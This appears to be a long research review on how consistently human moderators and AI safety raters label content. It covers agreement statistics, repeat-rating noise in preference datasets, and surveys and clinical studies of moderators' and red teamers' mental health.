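Language models offer a rough parallel to human moderators. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave two models a complete policy and asked them to cite the passages behind their decisions. The models cited only a small part of it, and when they reached different decisions, they tended to cite different passages. People who examined these disagreements barely agreed on which decision was right (kappa 0.27). If models given the full text rely on different rules, moderators working from memory may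 well do so too, but these studies did not test that.

### Telling a biased reviewer from a difficult queue

A manager who sees that one reviewer makes more mistakes than another cannot tell from this alone who is the better reviewer. Suppose two reviewers are equally good, and each misjudges 4% of easy posts and 20% of hard ones:

| | Easy posts | Hard posts | Mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
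| **Reviewer A** | 900 | 100 | 36 + 20 = 56 | 5.6% |
| **Reviewer B** | 300 | 700 | 12 + 140 = 152 | 15.2% |

Reviewer B looks nearly three times as bad but only had a harder queue. An auditor can avoid this by giving both reviewers the same posts, or by assigning posts at random. A standard statistical model then splits each decision into two parts:

log-odds that a reviewer removes a post = reviewer's strictness + post's apparent severity

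If one reviewer removes more of the same posts than colleagues do, the model attributes the difference to strictness. It places a post near the borderline if otherwise equally strict reviewers disagree about it.

Yang, Smart and Theron of Google demonstrate some simpler checks in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023). They used synthetic data in which three reviewers answered nine questions about each of 1,528 products. They calculated kappa separately for each question, and on four of them it was 0.65, 0.55, 0.09 and 0.40. When reviewers agree fairly well on most questions but hardly at all on one, the cause is probably a badly designed question rather than a bad reviewer.

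Yang and colleagues also test whether error rates differ between groups of reviewers by more than chance would explain. To judge a change in procedure, such as letting reviewers see a colleague's earlier answer, they recommend comparing how results changed over the same period in a group that adopted it and a group that did not. This helps to separate the effect of the change from anything that affected both groups. Because the data are synthetic, the paper demonstrates the methods but does not show how common biased reviewers or bad questions are.

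Comparing reviewers cannot reveal a bias that all of them share. In the model above, adding one point to every reviewer's strictness and subtracting one from every post's severity leaves the predictions unchanged. A uniformly strict team reviewing mild posts therefore looks the same as a moderate team reviewing worse ones.

Auditors need an outside reference to tell whether reviewers who agree with each other are applying the policy correctly. At Pinterest, specialists label a reference set of posts according to what the policy is meant to achieve. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company compares reviewers' decisions with these labels and also uses kappa, a measure of agreement among reviewers. A low kappa suggests that the policy is ambiguous or the training has failed. If kappa is high but reviewers often depart from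 the specialists' labels, they are all making the same mistake and need retraining on that point.

### Whether more detailed rules help

Written rules seem to increase agreement. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts about the Palestine-Israel conflict, Arabic-speaking annotators judged content both by Facebook's published standards and by their own opinion of what should come down. Kappa was 0.52 when they applied the standards and 0.37 when they relied on their opinions. The gain is worthwhile, but the annotators still disagreed a lot despite sharing a language and much of their culture. The study also compares Facebook's rules with no rules, so it provides little evidence about whether a longer policy would increase agreement more than a shorter one.

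Moderators in the Reddit logs seldom clashed over formatting, which suggests that precise rules cause fewer disputes. But formatting is easy to define precisely, with measures such as character limits, and no one has found a comparable measure for trolling.

Precise rules can also make moderators agree on the wrong result. Suppose a platform wants to remove slurs used as attacks. To stop its moderators from arguing, it gives them a list of words and tells them to remove any post containing one. They would all take down the party photo whose caption uses a slur in a friendly way. Kappa would be close to 1, even though the platform wanted to leave such posts up. Keyword bots are an extreme version of this problem, and the filter that searched for "tren" was probably more consistent than any human moderator in its subreddit.

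Policy writers could add an exception for people using a slur about their own group, but some of the disagreement would return. In hard cases like this, they often have to choose between a rule that people apply uniformly and one that produces the intended result.

Some researchers doubt that agreement should be the aim. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) argues that training annotators may raise their agreement at the expense of meaningful differences in how people interpret speech. This objection has limited force in content moderation, because a platform employs moderators to apply its policy rather than their own views. It is stronger when someone treats the labels as a record of what the public finds acceptable. Barnoy asked 863 registered users of a US publisher about real comments in categories such as hate speech, violence and personal attacks. The users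 would have published roughly two-thirds of the comments, and their decisions matched those of the publisher's AI system more closely than those of its professional moderators.

Detail in a policy is most useful where it settles a question that reviewers have been answering differently, provided the policy's writers also check the results against cases they have decided themselves. None of these studies tested this properly by giving similar reviewers either a short or a long version of one policy and scoring both groups against the writers' intended decisions.

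### Instructions for AI raters

Rule-based safety labels raise many of the same problems as moderation. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten annotators judged each item with the relevant rule in front of them, so they had no long policy to remember. Their answers matched the dataset's labels 88% of the time for basic user queries but only 73% for AI responses written to fall close to the line between safe and unsafe. A language model produced the dataset's labels, so some of the mismatches may be its mistakes. Still, a shorter rulebook alone would probably not settle borderline cases. Developers could instead concentrate detailed guidance on those cases, where raters are most likely to disagree.

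Instructions for safety labels should also specify what raters should ignore. For *PAM* (2025), experienced annotators scored AI responses for compliance with a written policy. In a pilot with 20 examples, they tended to confuse compliance with the general quality of a response, and they marked responses down for faults in the user's prompt. How polished a response is doesn't determine whether it is safe. Asking for a separate quality score might help raters distinguish quality from compliance.

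Developers also revise their instructions, as in Lambert's account of buyers throwing away early batches of data. Pinterest ties every moderation decision to a fixed version of the policy. An AI developer that did the same with its labels could tell whether two raters disagreed or had worked from different instructions.

Applying the lesson from moderation to preference labels requires more caution, because it is only an inference. Suppose a developer tells raters to prefer whichever answer contains more safety advice. Raters would probably agree on the lock question and choose the answer that recommends a locksmith, even if the developer wanted such advice only when there was some danger. Discarding every pair on which raters disagree would not remove this one. To catch the mistake, the developer would have to judge a sample of pairs itself, without using the instruction, and compare its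 choices with the raters'.

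## Repeat ratings and disagreement in AI training labels

Moderation studies mostly compare one person's decision with another's. Researchers have made the same comparison with preference labels and found at least as much disagreement. Few have checked whether raters give an item the same label when they see it again. If raters often contradict themselves, two raters who choose different answers may not hold different views.

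### How often raters prefer different answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets of preference labels. In MultiPref, four raters compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences between scores. They counted a pair as divided if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference.

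By this definition, raters were divided on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. One rater strongly preferred one answer while another strongly preferred the other on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, compared with about 0.5 when people judged whether online comments were acceptable. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues used a version of kappa that gives partial credit when ratings are close. The public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the items with the most disagreement, which the researchers put back, so developers who use that release see less disagreement than these figures show.

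The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and noted what the raters might have disagreed about. A pair could have several causes:

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
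| How technical the answer was | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| A refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to answer or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| A refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53, so people might disagree about which is better.

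Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than raters' errors. Their list of causes cannot establish this, because it includes only features of the request or the answers. The "mistakes" on it are the model's, and it has no category for a rater who misread the question or clicked at random. The researchers agreed fairly well with each other about the causes (kappa of about 0.6), but they were identifying what raters could reasonably have disagreed about. Length is nearly always available as an explanation because most pairs of answers differ somewhat in length, but a rater who chose the long answer about necklaces might have chosen the short one a week later.

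Strong preferences for opposite answers are better evidence that raters really disagree, because a rater who sees little difference between two answers is unlikely to call one much better. But some raters also change their scores dramatically when they rate the same answer again.

### Scoring the same answer twice

Ghafouri and colleagues found such changes in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. They looked for people who had scored the same answer to the same prompt, from the same model, on different occasions and given it scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 cases, with an average gap of 35 points, and sorted them by the most likely explanation:

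| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 25 (57%) | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement fault | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

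The "no opinion" cases are non-attitudes. Raters who form an opinion on the spot rely on whatever consideration comes to mind, so the neutral reply about Kanye West might seem balanced to them one day and evasive the next. A measurement fault means something went wrong with the task, such as the rater not reading the reply. Real preferences normally stay the same over time and across different wordings of the question, and Ghafouri and colleagues would use only these as a straightforward training signal.

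Nobody can observe directly which of these happened, so the researchers inferred it from the content, reasoning that no plausible preference could explain giving one greeting both 10 and 100. They also point out that they classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. This is weak support for the categories, because routine content was one of the signs they used to identify a non-attitude.

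The sample excluded people who gave the same answer the same score twice, so settled preferences could not appear in it. We therefore can't use the 2% to estimate how many PRISM ratings reflect real preferences, or the 57% to estimate how many have no opinion behind them. Identical answers are also more likely to recur in short, routine exchanges, where people have the least reason to hold an opinion.

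PRISM offers a rough minimum for how often people change their scores for the same answer. It contains about 683 pairs of nearly identical prompts scored by the same person, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them, or 20%. In about half of those 136 pairs, the chatbot had given different answers, which may well have deserved different scores. In the other 65, the answers were the same. Those 65 are nearly 10% of all 683 pairs, but the true rate is probably higher because many of the 683 presumably contained different answers. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many.

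### Scoring the same request in different words

The study's other dataset, PluriHarms, contains safety labels from 100 people, who scored requests to an AI for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody scored the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software to look for pairs of similar requests that the same people had scored, and found seven. They judged three of the pairs equivalent and expected people to give both requests in each about the same score.

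Most people did. Of 281 pairs of scores for equivalent requests, 71% were within 15 points of each other. But 47 of them, or 16.7%, differed by more than 30 points. That average combines three quite different results:

| Subject of the two requests | Average score, first version | Average score, second version | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
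| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Almost everyone could see that the Goldman Sachs questions were harmless, so they were easy to rate consistently. Without that pair, the share of large differences rises to 23%.

Large score differences were about as common for the app requests as for the reactor requests. Individual scores for the app requests moved in both directions and largely cancelled out, so a big enough panel would have reached the same verdict on either version. For the reactor requests, however, the average fell by 15 points between the two versions. Adding raters would not remove that difference, because the wording shifted many raters' scores in the same direction.

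The two reactor requests may not be fully equivalent, though. One asks how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", and the other asks for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdowns. A rater could reasonably see the first as sabotage and the second as reckless engineering. A single researcher decided which pairs matched. Still, a difference in emphasis hardly explains why one rater scored one version 100 and the other 0.

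In the remaining four pairs, the researchers expected one request to score as more harmful. In 31 of 392 cases (7.9%), raters scored the other request more than 15 points higher. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat, and 6 to a more graphic version. The dataset already excluded people who had failed attention checks, so carelessness is probably not the whole explanation. But seven pairs, only three of them equivalent, are too few to estimate how often wording changes safety labels. A follow-up survey adds little because it had only 15 participants, two of whom (13%) were inconsistent.

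### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. Here "inconsistent" has a different meaning. With no repeated requests to compare, the researchers measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected if that rater's prompts were grouped at random

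A ratio near 0 means the rater gave similar scores to everything in the theme. A ratio near 1 means the scores varied as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts.

But requests within a theme can differ in how harmful they are. Suppose one rater gives 90 to all five requests about self-injury. The ratio is 0, which counts as perfectly consistent. Another gives 10 to a question about warning signs, 95 to a request for methods, and scores in between to the rest. This rater's ratio could be close to 1, even though the scores may show a more careful reading.

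This affects how to interpret another of the study's results. People with ratios below the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the others. The researchers infer that unstable raters are more permissive, but another possible explanation is that people who treat whole subjects as dangerous tend to get low ratios.

The 18.6% figure is hard to reconstruct. According to the study's detailed account, the researchers simulated panels of five raters drawn from everyone, from the more consistent half or from the less consistent half. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the majority label changed for 17 prompts with the more consistent half and for 11 with the less consistent half. If the dataset has about 150 prompts, the two counts add up to roughly 18.6% of them. In that case, removing the less consistent raters changed only about 11% of labels. The researchers do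 not report how many labels would change if they removed a random half of the raters, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from inconsistency.

In their statistical model, the ratio varied over four times as much between themes as between people, and characteristics such as age, education and politics barely predicted it. This suggests that many raters give variable scores on some subjects, and that a few bad raters are not the main cause of the variation.

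### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Experts with similar training might agree more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists score 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health problems. After a 90-minute session in which they practised on examples and discussed their differences, the psychiatrists separately scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm.

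The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. It ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries" (how clearly an answer conveyed the AI's role and limits) to 0.295 for active listening. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores would raise reliability to between 0.22 and 0.56.

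These figures compare the eight qualities. To compare types of risk, the researchers calculated how far scores typically fell from the three psychiatrists' average. Disagreement was greatest on suicide, self-harm and psychosis. The distance was 0.60 points for answers about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. Hallucinations had a slightly higher figure than suicidal thoughts, and delusions came very close to self-harm, although the paper's abstract puts suicide and self-harm above every other category. The 0.14-point gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

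The psychiatrists disagreed most clearly about boundaries. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 96% of those that Rater A gave a 4. In an interview, Rater C said that to score high, an answer had to remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues describe this as a conflict over how AI should behave that further training could not settle.

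A simpler explanation may be that the scoring guide combined two questions in one score without explaining which mattered more. It describes a 2 as an answer that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, and a 4 as one that clearly states the AI's role and recommends professional care when needed. An answer that recommends a professional but never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Rater C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and Rater A on the referral. The two raters may well have different values too.

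Jafari and colleagues also appear to misread their own harm scale. In their scoring guide, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm. Rater C, a psychiatrist, had the highest average of the three raters, at 4.7, and so was apparently the least worried about harm. Yet they describe Rater C as the rater who found the answers most harmful and least helpful, and take this as a sign of a coherent clinical outlook.

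Three psychiatrists are enough to show that qualified raters can disagree persistently after training together, because a gap that recurs in hundreds of answers is not chance. The sample is too small to show how much psychiatrists in general disagree. The study also cannot establish that clinical outlook causes the disagreement, since only one person represented each outlook and the three also differed in specialty and years of experience. Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so the study did not measure how consistently they would score the same answer again.

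The low reliability does not carry over directly to preference labels, either, because the measure counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement. If Rater C always gave one point less than Rater A, they would disagree on every score but still prefer the same answer in every pair.

### Working out which rules raters follow

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists about their standards. Interviewing hundreds of raters would be expensive, and people's accounts of their own decisions can be unreliable. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead try to infer raters' rules from their labels.

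The researchers used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They used a language model to identify features of each conversation, such as the user asking for advice or the chatbot changing the subject. They fitted a short set of rules to each person's labels, for example "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject", and another set to labels from safety experts. Any rule that appeared only in a rater's set indicated where that person might disagree with the experts.

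Some raters marked conversations as unsafe because of what the user wrote, although they were asked to judge only the chatbot's reply. Oesterling and colleagues treat this as a misunderstanding of the task. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered such replies safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them, so these raters were not necessarily wrong.

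The researchers also compared demographic groups. In one conversation the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, and college-educated raters were more likely to consider this unsafe than those with less education. Several of the examples are based on a single conversation, and the researchers warn against concluding that education or age causes the differences.

To test the method, the researchers had a language model label the same texts twice, once as if weapons were acceptable and once as if drugs were. The fitted rules correctly showed the difference. But most of their checks used labels from language models, and people may label less consistently. With only 350 conversations and many possible features, some of the rules fitted to a person may describe coincidences. The method also shows what people disagree about, but not why. A rater who objects to a change of subject might think it morally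 wrong to leave a false claim unchallenged, or might believe the instructions require a correction.

Raters can also share a habit that the developer never intended. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from OpenAI, where some raters ranking answers to requests about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. The researchers attribute this to instructions that left too much to raters' own judgment. The example is an anecdote, and they do not report how many raters did this or what the instructions were. If most raters shared such a habit, repeat ratings would not expose it any better than measuring agreement between raters, because each rater would probably make the same choice again.

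### Noise or information about values

Developers who train on the majority label treat the minority's choices as noise. This is partly justified, since majority votes corrected some individual mistakes at Pinterest. Models trained with RLHF also work well in practice, which might mean much of the noise cancels out. Ghafouri and colleagues take this argument seriously but point out that evaluations can have the same problems as the training labels. If raters reward confident wording in both, for example, the model will seem better than it is.

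By contrast, Zhang et al. and Jafari et al. regard much of the disagreement as information about what different people want. A majority vote or an average discards that information. If one psychiatrist insists on a disclaimer and another thinks a referral is enough, their average score reflects a standard that neither holds.

Ghafouri and colleagues think both sides have overlooked the possibility that some labels may not reflect a preference at all. The rater who scored a greeting 10, 50 and 100, for example, was not expressing a minority opinion. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, traces disagreement to the data, the task or the raters. The survey makes a related distinction between systematic variation, which a model could learn to predict, and random variation, which it could not.

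Developers can measure how much of the disagreement in a particular dataset is lasting by having several raters judge the same pairs of answers twice. Let *b* be how often two different raters agree, and *s* how often raters agree with their own earlier choice. If everyone is equally likely to choose a given answer and differs only by chance, people will agree with themselves no more often than they agree with each other. If they hold different views, *s* will be higher than *b*. For a choice between two answers:

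lasting share of disagreement = (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

Suppose two raters agree on 70% of pairs and disagree on 30%. If raters repeat their own choice 95% of the time, the lasting share of the disagreement is (0.30 − 0.05) / 0.30, or 83%, so most of it reflects stable differences. If they repeat their choice only 75% of the time, the share is (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.30, or 17%, and most of the disagreement is noise.

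The calculation assumes that raters do not remember their first choice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, preferably in a later session, and giving each rater at least 15 to 20 repeated items. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Developers should also calculate the share separately for each kind of item, because the same people may have firm views about refusals and none about greetings.

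None of these studies had the data to do this. Zhang and colleagues had several raters for each pair but no repeat ratings. The repeat ratings in PRISM are incidental, and the psychiatrists scored each item only once. It is therefore unknown how much of the disagreement in MultiPref or HelpSteer2 is noise.

A lasting difference between raters may come from how they understand the instructions rather than from their values. For example, raters who believe they should judge the whole conversation will do so every time. To test this, a developer could look for the rule these raters seem to be following, clarify the instructions on that point and have the same people label the items again. If the difference disappears, it probably came from the instructions.

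Under this approach, the psychiatrists would give one score for whether an answer states that it comes from an AI and another for whether it recommends professional help. Raters A and C might then agree on both scores but still disagree about whether the disclaimer is necessary, which would be a difference in values. The new instructions would have to make the question clearer without settling that disagreement, since a rule requiring a disclaimer would overrule Rater A.

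## Surveys, clinical studies and experiments on reviewer strain

A reviewer's mood may be one reason the same person labels similar items differently. One of nine crowd workers in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) said that, on days when the whole world seemed too sensitive, they might mark a misogynistic tweet as not hateful. Many moderators spend hours a day on much worse material. Surveys and clinical studies suggest that many of them are distressed, but researchers have hardly studied whether distress makes their decisions less accurate.

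### Surveys of moderators

*Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few recent studies that tried to measure reviewers' wellbeing, and little agreement on what to measure. Ruth Spence of Middlesex University and colleagues reported one of the first large surveys in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*. They recruited moderators through professional networks and social media and asked them to pass the survey on to colleagues. Of the 213 people who started it, 167 finished.

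Their main measure was the CORE-10, a ten-item questionnaire covering anxiety, depression, trauma and everyday functioning over the past week. Scores run from 0 to 40, and scores up to 10 are in the non-clinical range.

With open recruitment like this, unhappy moderators may be more likely to respond, and nobody knows how many people ignored the invitation. Spence and DeMarco (2025) reduced this problem in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* by surveying moderators at a single company that serves the entertainment industry. About 160 of the company's roughly 200 moderators took part.

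| | First survey | Spence and DeMarco |
|---|---|---|
| **Healthy range on the CORE-10** | 6.9% | 24.4% |
| **Moderate to severe distress** | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| **Score of 13 or more, associated with clinical depression** | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| **Low wellbeing, on a separate scale** | 27.4% | 28.8% |

The second survey may have found less distress because the first attracted unhappy moderators, but the samples also differed in sex and location. The second had more men, who had reported less distress than women in the first survey, and this would lower the distress it found. It also had many more people in Asia, who had reported more distress than Europeans, and this would raise it. Neither survey had a comparison group. The closest benchmark comes from community samples, in which about 15% of people have low wellbeing, roughly half the share among moderators.

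In both surveys, moderators who saw distressing content every day reported more distress and more secondary trauma, meaning trauma symptoms that come from other people's suffering. Spence and DeMarco describe a dose-response effect, in which distress rises with exposure. But in their survey, people with daily exposure scored 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those with weekly or monthly exposure and 4.7 points higher than those with less. The two less exposed groups differed by only about 0.2 points, which looks more like a jump at daily exposure than a steady rise. Existing distress may also explain some of the reported exposure, because people who are already distressed may find more of what they see distressing.

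In the first survey, the link between exposure and distress was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for supportive colleagues, feedback on the value of the work and guilt about taking breaks. They conclude that support and feedback reduce the effect of the content. Their analysis doesn't quite test this, because it doesn't show that exposure has a smaller effect on moderators with more support. The same result could also arise if the moderators with daily exposure happened to have less support.

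### Clinical interviews

Questionnaires can identify people who may be ill, but a diagnosis normally requires an interview. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) used both in *I've Seen Enough*. They first surveyed 166 moderators, whom they recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About 26% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48% above the cut-off for depression. Among the 90 moderators who reported a traumatic experience that could qualify for a PTSD diagnosis, the share above the PTSD cut-off was 47.8%.

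The researchers then interviewed 19 moderators in the Seattle area and compared them with 26 data labellers and technical support staff, who did not expect to see distressing content at work:

| | Moderators (19) | Labellers and support staff (26) |
|---|---|---|
| **Above PTSD questionnaire cut-off** | 26% | 15% |
| **Current PTSD, by interview** | 1 person | None |
| **Above depression questionnaire cut-off** | 42% | 31% |
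| **Current mood disorder, by interview** | 3 people | None |
| **Past major depression, by interview** | 11 people | 7 people |
| **Hazardous drinking, by questionnaire** | 2 people | 10 people |

Five of the 19 moderators scored above the PTSD cut-off on the questionnaire, but interviewers diagnosed only one. This suggests that the 26% in the international survey may greatly overstate how many of its respondents have PTSD. Because the interview result comes from only 19 people, the true rate among similar moderators could be anywhere from almost zero to about a quarter.

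Gauthier and colleagues report a very large difference in the severity of PTSD symptoms between moderators and a comparison group, 1.5 standard deviations, but part of it seems to come from the method. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators had one, since repeatedly viewing traumatic material for work counts, but only one person in the comparison group did. The other 25 apparently scored zero automatically. The moderators averaged only about 5 points out of 80, and the two groups did not differ significantly on the questionnaire.

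The paper reports that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, but that figure is based on three cases among moderators and none in the comparison group. Three months later, the groups no longer differed. The difference in past depression is based on more people, but some of those episodes may have happened before the person became a moderator. The researchers did not assess the moderators before they started the job, so they cannot tell how much of the difference the work caused.

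Spending more hours a day with distressing content did not predict worse symptoms. But most moderators in the study spent about four hours a day or less on such content, perhaps because employers limit it, so this is only weak evidence that hours don't matter.

### Psychiatric assessments in Kenya

Much higher figures come from Kenya, where former Facebook moderators sued over their work for a contractor now called Sama. According to RNZ (2024), 144 of the 185 claimants volunteered for psychological assessment, and the psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya classed 81% of those assessed as having severe PTSD. He said they had seen videos of murders, suicides and child sexual abuse every day. In an affidavit quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he said that many were still in a precarious emotional state about a year after they had stopped moderating.

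If the diagnoses are right, about 117 people had severe PTSD after doing this work, which is serious whatever the rate among other moderators. But the people in the sample had joined a lawsuit over the job and then volunteered for an assessment, and those with symptoms had more reason to do both. The 81% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how common PTSD is among moderators, or even among the contractor's staff.

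To work out prevalence, we would need to know how many people had done the job and how many of those not assessed were ill. Suppose the contractor had employed 500 moderators. If nobody outside the assessed group was ill, the rate would be 117 out of 500, or 23%. It would be higher if some ill moderators had stayed out of the claim, perhaps because they could not face describing what they had seen.

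The lawsuit could also have affected the diagnoses. Claimants knew their symptoms mattered to the case, which can influence how people describe them even when they are honest, and Kanyanya gave evidence for one side. An independent psychiatrist could check this by reassessing the claimants, ideally alongside former colleagues who had not sued, without knowing who was claiming.

None of this makes the diagnoses wrong. The Seattle interviews don't contradict them either, because PTSD could be rare in one workplace and common in another. Most of the Seattle moderators earned at least $90,000 a year, and they may have seen less extreme material. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a diagnosis of PTSD in a moderator treated in Barcelona. A single diagnosis like this shows that the condition occurs, but not how often.

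### AI raters and red teamers

There is less evidence about people who label data for AI. In the Seattle group, which included both labellers and customer service staff, 31% scored above the cut-off for depression. This suggests that strain is possible without disturbing content, though customer service staff have their own sources of stress.

In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22 about their experiences of moderation, data labelling and red teaming (adversarial testing of AI models). Twenty-four of the 67 did both moderation and labelling, so the workforces overlap, but only nine did any red teaming. The researchers recruited participants through technology companies, contractors and personal referrals, and the sample is too small and selective to show how common any problem is.

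Moderators look at what other people have already posted, while red teamers have to think up harmful requests themselves, often while playing someone malicious, and then document what the model produces. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, give the example of adopting a white supremacist's point of view and coded language to see whether a model will write racist content. They argue that helping to create such material could cause moral injury, the guilt or shame people feel after taking part in something they believe is wrong. They cite *AURA* as finding moral injury, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness among red teamers.

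Much of Pendse and colleagues' case that red teaming may harm the people who do it relies on analogies. US veterans who killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than those who had not, even after researchers adjusted for exposure to violence. In a virtual-reality experiment, people showed signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a character they knew was not real. The reaction was weaker when the character communicated only by text, which is closer to testing a chatbot. These findings make harm to red teamers plausible, but stress during an experiment is very different from lasting illness. Pendse and colleagues also note that red teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about the work. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) acknowledges that there is little empirical research on the psychological effects of red teaming.

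Pendse and colleagues also misquote Spence's first survey, writing that 93.1% of moderators had moderate to severe distress. That figure is the share who scored above the healthiest range, and nearly half of the sample scored too low to count as clinical cases.

The moderation surveys are most relevant to raters who label violent or sexual material for safety. A rater comparing two answers about picking a lock sees nothing disturbing, so these surveys give little reason to expect trauma from most preference labelling.

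### Fatigue and the order of items

A distressed reviewer may still apply the rules correctly, so evidence that the work harms reviewers does not by itself show that their labels get worse. Researchers have suggested several ways strain could affect judgments, and fatigue is among the easiest to test.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, analysed 44,550 labels from 908 people in the US. Each person was given 50 tweets and judged whether they were hate speech and whether they were offensive. The researchers randomised the order of the tweets, so the last should have been no milder than the first. But people were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first (about 29% versus 31%), and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive (about 54% versus 59%).

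The effects are small, and Beck and colleagues say fatigue or boredom is only one possible explanation. Early tweets may have changed how people saw later ones, or people may have become better at the task. The tweets had no agreed correct labels, so we don't know whether the later judgments were worse. Everyone who labelled a batch saw it in the same order, and the researchers concede that a fault in the randomisation could have produced the trend. They tested five versions of the task with two labels each, and found a significant effect in five of the ten combinations.

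The result also can't be extended to a full working day. If the hate speech rate kept falling at the same speed, it would reach zero before 600 tweets, so the decline must slow at some point. It might also reverse after a break.

The order effect would still matter in a safety dataset if all raters saw the items in the same order. Most of them would lean towards calling the late items harmless, and a majority vote would keep that bias. Giving each rater a different random order would spread the effect across the items.

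Research on fatigue in other watching tasks goes back to at least the 1940s, when the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Moderation differs because software or users have already flagged much of the queue and violations are not rare. Beck and colleagues also cite survey research in which people give more careless answers as questionnaires get longer. Both findings support the idea that fatigue affects labelling, but neither comes from a study of labelling.

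### Hurried decisions

Moderators work in a hurry. *To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 moderators in India. The University of Queensland's summary of the research, *Judgement call* (2025), gives a typical workload of 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or about 19 seconds each. Moderators often dealt with the quickest cases first and left complicated ones waiting. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps while making it less visible took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it.

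This could produce systematic errors, because everyone using the same screen has the same reason to choose removal. AI labelling may have similar problems. In Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers, more than half of those given an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short for accurate work.

Chatterjee and colleagues attribute the hurry to targets, but they did not measure how many decisions were wrong. A moderator could plausibly also skip through a violent video because it is upsetting and miss a violation near the end, but these studies did not compare moderators' distress with how long they watched. In an article for NRI Affairs, the researchers say there is little data on whether working conditions affect moderation decisions.

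### Desensitisation and alertness to threat

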